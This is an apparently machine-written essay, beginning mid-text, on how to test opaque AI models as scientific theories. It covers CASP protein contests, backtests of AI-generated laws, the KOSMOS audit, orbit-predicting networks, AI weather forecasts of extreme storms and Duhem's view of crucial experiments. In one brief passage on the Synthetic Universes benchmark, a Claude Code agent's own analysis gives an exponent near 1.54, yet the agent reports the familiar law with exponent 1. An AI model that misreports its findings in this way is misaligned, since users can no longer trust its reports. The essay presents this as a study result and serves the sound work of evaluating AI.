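The tester can do all this without understanding the network. The hardest part is keeping the outcomes away from the model, and a leak would invalidate the other steps.

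### CASP, a blind contest for protein structures

Biologists have run a contest of this kind, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. A few years before it began, several groups had reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did much less well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists founded CASP in response.

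Laboratories that are about to solve a structure give CASP the protein's amino-acid sequence and keep the structure to themselves. For CASP17, the 2026 round, CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* asked them to release nothing about the structure for at least four weeks, including in preprints, abstracts and pictures on web pages. A laboratory can also deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, which keeps CASP targets hidden for eight weeks. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours to respond to a sequence and other groups have two weeks. Each team may normally submit up to five models of a structure. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structure without knowing who made them, and CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part they assess.

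CASP does not make teams freeze their software. Expert groups can change their methods from one protein to the next, so their results test the people and the software together. Results from automated servers come closer to testing the software alone. Expert groups did better than servers for much of CASP's history, but in 2024 a server had the best overall results on single proteins, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

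The main score for single proteins is GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds how far apart the two put the central carbon atom of each amino acid. The score is then

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. If a model has 60% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores about 84. A score around 20 is largely random, a score around 50 means that the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 is as good as a model built from experimental data. A model with one badly misplaced section still gets credit for the rest.

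Predictors did badly in the first contest, and in 1997 *The New York Times* summed up the field with the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". In 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that its average over 96 targets was 88, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best models from other groups scored below 60.

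AlphaFold 2's results were so good that the assessors, who knew it only as group 427, wondered whether the group had cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check this with a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their X-ray data for almost ten years. Nobody had the structure, so it could not have leaked. X-ray measurements record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction but not the phases of the scattered waves, which a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, compared with about 55 for the next best, and they readily solved the structure with it.

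AlphaFold 2's high scores on dozens of unpublished structures are very strong evidence that it works, even though nobody can interpret its weights. A method that captured nothing real about protein structure would have almost no chance of doing so well. But this evidence covers only proteins whose structures laboratories can solve. Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 2 had solved the basic prediction problem for most proteins, provided that the protein does fold and the program can consult databases of known sequences and structures.

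Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no improvement on single proteins between 2022 and 2024, probably because the best models were already about as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that for every target at least one entry had the right overall fold. However, someone who needs a structure would have to choose among entries from the 110 groups in the 2024 round without knowing which is best. Most groups were poor even at ranking their own models. Scoring only the model that each group lists first is therefore a fairer test of what a user would get.

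Some of the failures showed where current methods stop working. For RNA molecules with no known relative to copy from, almost all the models were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Even the group that did best on complexes of antibodies or similar molecules with their targets did poorly on three of the eight.

CASP also shows that when predictions are about as accurate as measurements, a mismatch in a blind test doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. Most predictors modelled one loop of a viral protein as a rigid helix, but the experiment had found it to be flexible. Yuan and colleagues think the predicted shape might be a real alternative form of the protein, which only more experiments could show. For three other targets in 2024, an assessor used the computed models to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

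For CASP17, the organisers shifted attention to harder problems, such as antibody complexes, RNA and very large proteins. The results came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for China's Xinhua news agency, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects from the models they produce. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself. An entry can also rank first even if every entry is poor, so the result does not show that EnsembleFold has solved antibody complexes.

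### Scoring written theories against later papers

A theory stated in words needs a judge, unlike a predicted structure, which a program can score. Theorizer also produced far too many laws for anyone to test each one with new experiments. Jansen and colleagues therefore used a backtest, in which a system works only from knowledge up to a past date and testers score it on what came later. The laws, all about AI research, rested on knowledge up to June 2025, and the evidence came from 4,554 papers published in the following six months.

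For each law, a language model wrote about five predictions and a scoring scheme for each. The scheme set out what a paper had to measure to count as a test, and which results would support or contradict the prediction. If a law said that some technique improves machine translation, for instance, a paper counted only if it reported the quality of translations with and without the technique. The score for each prediction was

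precision = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

As a baseline, Jansen and colleagues had the same language model write laws from memory, without looking up any papers.

| How the system wrote the laws | Share of tested predictions that held | Laws with at least one relevant paper | Predictions with any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking novelty, with papers | 61% | 16% | 6% |
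| Seeking novelty, from memory | 34% | 4% | 1% |
| Seeking accuracy, with papers | 90% | 51% | 24% |
| Seeking accuracy, from memory | 88% | 45% | 20% |

Reading the literature clearly seems to have helped when the system was trying to be novel. But the 61% success rate leaves out every prediction that no paper tested. Jansen and colleagues had good reason to exclude these, since an untested prediction hasn't failed, and treating it as a failure would count against the most original laws. However, only about 6% of all the predictions in that group had any evidence, with roughly 4% having held and 2% having failed. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 98%, depending on how many of the untested predictions are correct.

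The tested predictions are also unlikely to be representative of the rest. Researchers tend to test ideas they expect to work and often leave negative results unpublished, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. If half of all predictions were true, but failed tests were only half as likely to be published as successful ones, two-thirds of the published tests would be successes. This bias should matter less for the comparison between 61% and 34%, because both kinds of law were tested against the same published literature, although the lower figure comes from only 34 laws.

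The language model's confidence cannot replace the missing tests, because it was too high for both kinds of novelty-seeking prediction. The model estimated that 76% of those made with papers and 67% of those made from memory would hold.

A backtest is cheaper than a preregistered trial but offers weaker protection. The later papers already existed when the researchers ran the test, so the result is valid only if the date limits kept those papers out of the system. The same team also built and scored the system. Someone could fix both problems by publishing the predictions now and asking another group to score them in six months.

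### The KOSMOS audit

When an AI system has already analysed the data and announced a finding, it is too late to preregister anything, but testers can still check how often a meaningless hypothesis would have done as well. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this for three radiation biology hypotheses from KOSMOS, a system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses on its own. They compared the hypotheses with null models, which they built by putting thousands of random genes, or random sets of genes, through the same analysis.

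KOSMOS proposed that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell then switches on the genes controlled by p53, a protein that responds to such damage. Across four cell types the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be more accurate, because four cell types are too few to test it. Four things can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 8% of the time (2 in 24) and miss the usual 5% threshold.

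Another hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly certain groups of genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells. OGT's correlation was 0.23, which 34% of random genes matched. CDO1's was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

That verdict looks too generous. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and 0.39% of them is 78. If KOSMOS found CDO1 by searching these data for strong correlations, it was bound to find an unusual gene. A fairer null model would include the search. Testers could shuffle the radiation responses among the 16 cell lines, find the best-correlated gene, and repeat this many times to see how strong the best correlation usually is by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the literature may also have guided KOSMOS to CDO1, which would make the result more impressive.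 But they used the same data as KOSMOS, and they agree that independent data would be better.

The last hypothesis was that the combined activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data from 248 patients, a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.007, which would normally count as strong evidence. But the test compared the genes only with no effect, which was too easy a baseline. The 12 genes scored 0.613 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance, and only 1.7% of random sets of genes did as well. However, 37% of random sets equalled or beat them on how sharply the risk of recurrence rose with the genes' activity. Nusrat and Nusrat called the result plausible but uncertain. They suspect that the 12 genes mostly reflect how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, which many other sets of genes would also reflect.

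### The problem of mass-produced hypotheses

AI systems can produce thousands of hypotheses, too many for people to audit by hand. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that verification is becoming the bottleneck. Even if scientists could test every hypothesis and preregistered every test, most of the hypotheses that passed might be false.

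Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. A true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing the test (the test's power), and a false one has a 5% chance (the false-positive rate).

| | Number | Expected to pass | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| False hypotheses | 990 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57.5 | 942.5 |

Only 8 of the 57.5 hypotheses expected to pass are true, or about 14%. The test is reasonably good, since a true hypothesis is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.8/0.05). But the odds against each hypothesis were 99 to 1 before the test, and a pass only lowers them to about 6 to 1.

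So few of the passes are true because few of the hypotheses were true to begin with, not because many were tested. If the system produced 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality, 14% of those that passed would still be true. If 10% were true to begin with, about 64% of the passes would be true. Scientists usually raise this initial share by discarding badly reasoned ideas before testing them, which is harder when they cannot follow the reasoning. They can also use a stricter test. With the original share of true hypotheses, if only 0.1% of false ones passed and the power stayed at 80%, about 89% of the passes would be true, though the experiments would have to be larger. Testing the survivors again would also help.

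Preregistration matters because it keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. Suppose ten of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and researchers measure five unrelated outcomes for each hypothesis and report whichever looks best. A false hypothesis then has a 1 − 0.95⁵ chance of passing, or about 23%, so around 224 of the 990 false ones pass. Even if all ten true hypotheses pass, they make up only about 4% of the successes.

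Reporting every result matters just as much. Someone who hears only about 57 successful predictions might be impressed. Someone who knows that there were 1,000 tests would expect 50 successes even if every hypothesis were false. Readers can then estimate how good the system's hypotheses are:

share true = (share that passed − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If 5.75% passed, the estimate is 1%. This estimate is rough because chance alone could easily change the number of passes by about seven, and 50 passes would give an estimate of zero.

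### Safe predictions and other limits

A preregistered prediction can be honest, new and correct but provide almost no support for a theory if every rival theory would have made the same prediction. Tested predictions from Theorizer's accuracy-seeking laws succeeded at a rate of 0.90 when the system had read the papers and 0.88 when it hadn't, a ratio of only 1.02. For the novelty-seeking laws, the rates were 0.61 and 0.34, a ratio of about 1.8.

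A good scoring rule can remove the reward for playing safe. One option is to give credit for assigning the actual outcome more probability than the baseline did:

credit = log₂(probability from the theory / probability from the baseline)

Suppose the network gives a compound a 90% chance of killing the bacterium. If 60% of the compound's family kill it, and the baseline uses that figure, a success earns log₂(1.5), or about 0.6 points. If the figure is only 3%, a success earns log₂(30), or about 4.9 points, while a failure loses about 3.3. A network that repeats the baseline's probabilities earns nothing.

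How good a blind prediction looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. In 2024, CASP assessed predictions of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. For comparison, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3, which comfortably beat every team that had entered, and AutoDock Vina, a popular older program that did relatively badly. If Vina had been the only baseline, the best entrants might have seemed to be setting a new standard.

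Progress over time is also hard to measure, because the targets change from one contest to the next. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the best average score for most protein complexes rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.59 in 2024, on a scale that runs to 1. The assessors used ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold 2, to judge whether the newer targets were easier. But ColabFold's databases and weights had also changed between the two contests, so it was not a fixed baseline. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think easier targets may explain part of the gain.

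A preregistered test also applies only to the version of the model tested. If the company retrains its network, the fingerprint changes, and the old results are only indirect evidence about the new network. They may be good evidence if the changes were small, but nobody can confirm that by reading the weights. The easiest safeguard is to run the new version on both the old targets and fresh ones. A drop on the old targets would be a warning, but a high score could just mean that those targets had entered the training data.

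## Predictions outside the training range

AlphaFold 2's record in CASP is strong evidence that it will do well on the next protein of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that the network contains general rules of folding that would hold for molecules unlike any in its training data. A successful prediction may support the claim that a model is reliable on cases like those in its training data, or the claim that it contains a law, meaning a relationship that also holds in conditions the training data do not cover. Predictions that fall well inside the training range do not distinguish between these claims, even if they are use-novel, preregistered and blind.

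### Two formulas for a pendulum

Suppose someone measures the force that pulls a pendulum back towards the vertical, at angles up to 10 degrees, with an error of about 1% in each measurement. One person fits the formula force = kθ to the data, and another fits force = k sin θ, where θ is the angle in radians. Each formula has one adjustable constant, so neither is likely to overfit. With k = 1, they give:

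| Angle | kθ | k sin θ | Excess of kθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0873 | 0.0872 | 0.1% |
| 10° | 0.1745 | 0.1736 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 0.524 | 0.500 | 4.7% |
| 90° | 1.571 | 1.000 | 57% |
| 180° | 3.142 | 0 | – |

Below 10 degrees, the two formulas predict almost the same result, so another measurement there has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Telling the formulas apart would take a great many such measurements, but one at 90 degrees would be enough. At 180 degrees, with the pendulum balanced upside down on a rigid rod, kθ predicts the strongest pull, but the true force is zero.

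### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Newton's laws later gave the same orbits and the forces behind them, and also applied to much besides planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits had also learned Newtonian mechanics.

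Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, in solar systems with one to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet where it was.

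The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new data set) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

In a larger test, on about 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression to look for a formula that described the network's forces. They made the task easier by including two true values from every system in the test. The masses do not change within a system, so the network only had to work out how force varies with distance. They repeated the analysis on five samples of the results and got five different formulas. One was the nested-sine formula in which the planet's mass is missing. Two others were

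F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. Neither contains the distance at all.

Symbolic regression returns some formula even for outputs that follow no simple rule, so its results don't show that the network contained five definite laws. As a control, the researchers replaced the network with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this program's outputs in all five samples. The data and the method were therefore good enough to find the law if the network had been using it.

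### The inductive bias probe

A network might predict forces badly and still have learned other parts of Newtonian mechanics, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, based on inductive bias. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when a few examples fit many patterns. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned this should favour patterns that depend on the state, whatever new quantity it has to predict.

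Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a candidate theory and lists what makes up the state according to that theory.
2. The tester creates many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits there were 100 data sets with 100 examples each, and the outputs were randomly weighted sums of the parts of the state.
3. The tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each data set.
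4. The tester runs every copy on the same new cases and calculates, for each pair of cases x and x′,

   similarity(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

   where m(x) is a copy's output for case x and the average is over all the copies.
5. The tester does the same for an "oracle", a model that receives the true state directly.

The network's inductive bias towards the theory is the average similarity of its outputs for pairs of cases that have a given similarity under the oracle. If the network generalised as the oracle does, a graph of its average similarity against the oracle's similarity would be a straight line at 45 degrees. The orbit network's graph was far from that line, because the network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly identical states. A network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both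 bodies move noticeably, did no better.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well even if it represents the state poorly. Networks trained on game records nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned some of them to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. Training had only required the networks to predict the next move, and they had tracked enough of the board to do that. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's next position without calculating any forces.

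Vafa and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the probe, which is that a tester has to specify a theory to compare the network with. That is easy for orbits, but if nobody has a theory of what a network has learned about, the probe can only rule out candidates that people think of. The probe also measures what a network readily learns next, so it could miss a law that the network contains in a form that 100 examples do not bring out.

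### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code. The network had no information at the start that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the trained network's codes, they got an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly calculate a force that depends on the square of the distance.

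They therefore trained new transformers on coordinates in the form of ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they checked which quantities they could read from its internal representations, the numbers by which it encodes its input:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
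|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. A network given only two positions seems to calculate the force, like Newton. The network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore have picked the network that had not learned the force law.

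This is a good answer to the suggestion that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics, but it helps less when researchers do not know the law they are looking for. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require only a planet's position and velocity, which two successive positions supply. They also had to know to look for force. Being able to read the force from a network also does not show that the network uses it.

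They speculate that only the Newtonian kind of network would predict accurately in cases far from its training data. One could test this by running both kinds on an object moving fast enough to escape its star. Such an object follows a hyperbola, so a network that can only fit ellipses should predict its path incorrectly.

### Synthetic Universes

Many language models can recite Newton's law but may not be able to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a planet's path and 2% of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and the models' estimates of the remaining forces were mostly poor. Even a model that produces an inverse-square law may only be recalling it, as Zhang and Li's agents recalled PECAM1.

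*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) uses a benchmark called Synthetic Universes, which pairs simulated worlds that obey familiar laws with "twisted twins" that obey slightly different ones. An agent built on Claude Code received measurements from a world, with neutral names for the variables, and had to report an equation. Chauhan scored each equation on prediction and mechanism. An equation passed on prediction if it forecast both the rest of the motion and a new motion from a different starting point with an error below a fixed threshold of 0.10. It passed on mechanism if it had the right mathematical form.

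| | Familiar law | Altered law | Predicted well | Found the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | force ∝ 1/r² | force ∝ 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | force ∝ v | force ∝ v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | force ∝ x | force ∝ x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | force ∝ sin θ | force ∝ sin θ × (1 + 0.4θ) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In one of the gravity runs, the agent noticed that the point of closest approach shifted from one orbit to the next. It correctly concluded that the exponent could not be 2 and estimated it as 2.30. Most of the gravity equations still failed on prediction, probably because the effects of small errors in their constants built up over time. For example, if an equation makes each orbit 1% too short, the predicted planet is a tenth of an orbit ahead after ten orbits.

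Drag had the opposite effect because it slows everything down, which brings the predictions of different laws closer together. In one run, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1 because it was simpler. The wrong law passed, with errors of 0.02 and 0.08. In one of the pendulum runs, the agent reported a force proportional to the angle, like kθ above, and its errors were below 0.01. The test motions were new but too similar to the original ones to expose the mistake.

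Chauhan planned 60 runs but attempted only 23, of which 22 received a grade. Only two of the graded runs were in worlds with familiar laws, so the results do not show whether familiar laws misled the agent or the altered worlds were simply harder. The results also come from a single agent. But they do show that an agent can predict accurately without finding the right mechanism, and the reverse. In the 20 graded runs with altered laws, the agent predicted accurately but missed the mechanism in six, found the mechanism but did not predict accurately in three, and succeeded at both in two.

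### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is one of the best places to test whether a network can go beyond its training range, because the stakes are high and there are decades of records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) set a known limit on the training range of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns from records of past weather. They trained versions of it without any tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five, by removing every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, since lower pressure means a stronger storm. This removed about a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other versions after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms.

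They then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The controls did about as well as the versions trained on all the data, and usually forecast that the storms would become very strong. The versions that had never seen a strong storm forecast that the pressure would level off not far below 988 hectopascals. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than that, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm at most, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Yet these versions were as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm paths.

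Researchers trained other versions on data that left out strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in the missing region, though usually not as well as versions trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from strong storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

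In April 2024 a storm over Dubai dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the surrounding area. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres, but two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 five days ahead, an apparent counterexample. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which such storms never produced more than 30 millimetres outside Dubai. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures well.

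The researchers conclude that GraphCast had learned from heavy rain elsewhere and had not extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai. They are probably right, but this experiment is less decisive than the one with hurricanes, because the altered data contained false storms that had the winds and moisture for heavy rain but only 30 millimetres of it. A model that could extrapolate might have learned from these storms not to do so.

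The problem extends beyond a few storms. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's record for that month in the training data. GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, were generally more accurate on average than the leading European physics-based model, but in the record-breaking cases the physics-based model was more accurate than every AI model tested at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

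Newer AI models are much better at forecasting cyclones, but this does not show that they can forecast storms stronger than those in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called FGN predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the European physics-based system, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. Accurate tracks are not evidence of extrapolation, because even the versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted tracks well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that also forecasts wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. It was trained partly on a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, which makes it more reliable for storms like those, but nobody has yet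 shown how well it forecasts stronger ones.

### Choosing a test when nobody knows the limits

Someone testing an opaque theory has to start from its training data and consider more than one variable at a time. The Dubai storm's rainfall was far outside the local range, but the training data included similar storms elsewhere. For the hurricanes, the reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help because different physical processes drive them. Testers therefore need to ask whether the data include anything that works in the same way and is at least as extreme. They can answer this without understanding the network, provided they understand the phenomenon.

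If the training data are secret or too large to search, testers can limit the training range by removing some cases and retraining. This takes a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues trained 25 versions of FourCastNet, each of which took about a week on four processors, and they chose it partly because it needed much less computing to train than newer models. Results from a retrained model are also only indirect evidence about the model people use. For a language model trained on most of physics, altering the physical laws is a more practical way to test it outside its training data.

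A test outside the training range can still be too easy. It is too easy if a formula that testers know to be wrong would also pass, as linear drag did in Synthetic Universes.

It also helps to test a model at increasing distances from its training range. A single distant test shows only whether the model fails there, while a series shows how quickly its errors grow. This gives users a measured limit in place of the one a readable theory would supply. The series should include more than extreme events that happened, because a model that constantly forecasts disasters would do well on those. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the occasions when a model forecast a record, whether or not one followed.

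One failed prediction outside the training range can be strong evidence that a network does not contain a general law, but it gives little reason to doubt the network's predictions within that range. Suppose a network that contained the law would pass such a test 90% of the time, and one that only works within its training range would pass 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely if the network does not contain the law (0.9/0.1). If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, a failure lowers the probability that the network contains the law to 10%. A network that contains the law could still fail because of a faulty experiment or a slightly wrong constant, like those that probably spoiled the gravity predictions. Both kinds of network work well inside the training range, so the failure is no reason to trust either of them less there.

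A clockmaker can keep using kθ even though it fails at 90 degrees, because a clock's pendulum swings only a few degrees and the clockmaker controls how far. Weather forecasters have no such control over whether the next hurricane falls within the training range.

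## Crucial experiments between theories that cannot be read

Measuring a pendulum at 90 degrees is a good way to test two formulas that agree at small angles, because they differ by 57% there. Scientists call an experiment crucial when rival theories predict incompatible outcomes. The idea goes back to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote of the "fact of the cross", a phrase he took from the crosses that mark the roads at an intersection.

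Crucial experiments seem well suited to opaque theories, because a tester needs to know only what each theory predicts. They also save effort by testing cases where the predictions differ, since two accurate networks make the same predictions in nearly all ordinary cases.

### Duhem's two objections

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that crucial experiments are impossible in physics. His main example was an experiment on light. Newton had held that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light is a wave, implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. Many physicists concluded that light must be a wave.

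Duhem objected that Newton's prediction followed from the projectile hypothesis only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. Foucault's result showed that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try. Henri Poincaré had done something similar when Otto Wiener believed he had refuted a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Poincaré showed that the claim could survive if physicists changed their assumption about which kind of energy determines brightness. Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who cannot examine each part separately, as a watchmaker can, and has to infer what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole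 body.

Duhem also objected that refuting one theory does not prove its rival. If one of two contradictory statements in geometry is false, the other must be true, but in physics there may always be a theory that nobody has thought of. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could be an electrical disturbance, an option Foucault's contemporaries had not considered. Physicists now accept that light also behaves in some ways like particles, which supports Duhem's decision not to rule out projectiles for good.

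### What a crucial experiment can still do

Duhem's objections show that a crucial experiment cannot prove a theory, but they leave open whether it can provide strong evidence. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, points out that Duhem's argument assumes scientists may use only deductive reasoning. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) distinguishes crucial experiments from decisive ones. On this view, a successful crucial experiment confirms one of the theories under test and refutes the others, but it need not settle the matter for good or refute every possible rival.

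The search for the Higgs boson, which the standard theory of particle physics needed to explain why other particles have mass, shows how physicists cope with both problems. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, argue that the search was a crucial experiment. The Large Hadron Collider could search the whole range of remaining possible masses, so failing to find the particle would have counted heavily against the standard theory. In 2012 each of its two main detectors recorded a signal that background noise would hardly ever produce. Physicists could trust their auxiliary assumptions because these rested on a long series of earlier precision experiments and the checks developed in them. But some rival theories predicted several Higgs bosons, one of which might closely resemble the standard one. At first, therefore, physicists agreed only that they had found "a" Higgs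 boson, and they went on measuring its properties.

A crucial experiment's evidence against the losing theory often outlasts its support for the winner. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through a magnetic field. Classical physics predicted that the beam would spread out, and an early quantum theory predicted that it would split. It split, and many physicists took this as a victory for the early quantum theory. As Mättig and Stöltzner recount, the experiment had actually measured the spin of the electron, which nobody had yet proposed. The early quantum theory was soon replaced, but the result still counts against classical physics. *Crucial Experiments Vindicated* argues, in discussing Foucault, that scientists can describe such results in terms that favour neither theory, so the results remain usable when the theories change.

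### When nobody can take the theory apart

Opacity makes the problem of auxiliary assumptions easier in one way. A physicist had to derive from Newton's theory how light would behave in water, and each step could add an assumption. A network outputs its prediction directly, so most of the remaining assumptions are about the experiment.

Suppose one network predicts that a compound will kill a bacterium and another predicts that it won't. On 10% of plates something goes wrong and the bacteria survive whatever the compound does. On 2% they die for an unrelated reason. Survival is then about 10 times as likely (0.98/0.10) if the second network is right about the compound as if the first is. If the tester reduces undetected faults to 1% of plates by putting a known antibiotic on each one, the ratio rises to about 98.

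Finding a fault inside the network is much harder. Poincaré could name the assumption about brightness that physicists might give up, but nobody can point to the weights that stand for such an assumption. The tester is therefore worse off than Duhem's doctor, who at least knows which organs a body has.

A tester may also want to know whether a failure refutes a general idea or only one network that embodies it. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) points out that a network's predictions depend on its architecture as well as its data, and possibly on the training algorithm and the random numbers used to start training. A single network may therefore fail only because of its random starting values. Training several copies from different starting values is a simple way to check this, and it does not require reading the weights.

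Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, state more exactly what testers lose when they cannot read the candidate theories. They consider equations that are each missing some terms of the true law but have the right coefficients for the terms they keep. A tester who can read the equations can assemble the whole law, as long as every term appears in at least one of them, but a tester who can only run them needs experiments that separate the terms. For example, if the results of every experiment depend on two unknown quantities only through their sum, repeating the experiments will not reveal either quantity. The tester has to find an experiment whose result depends differently on each.

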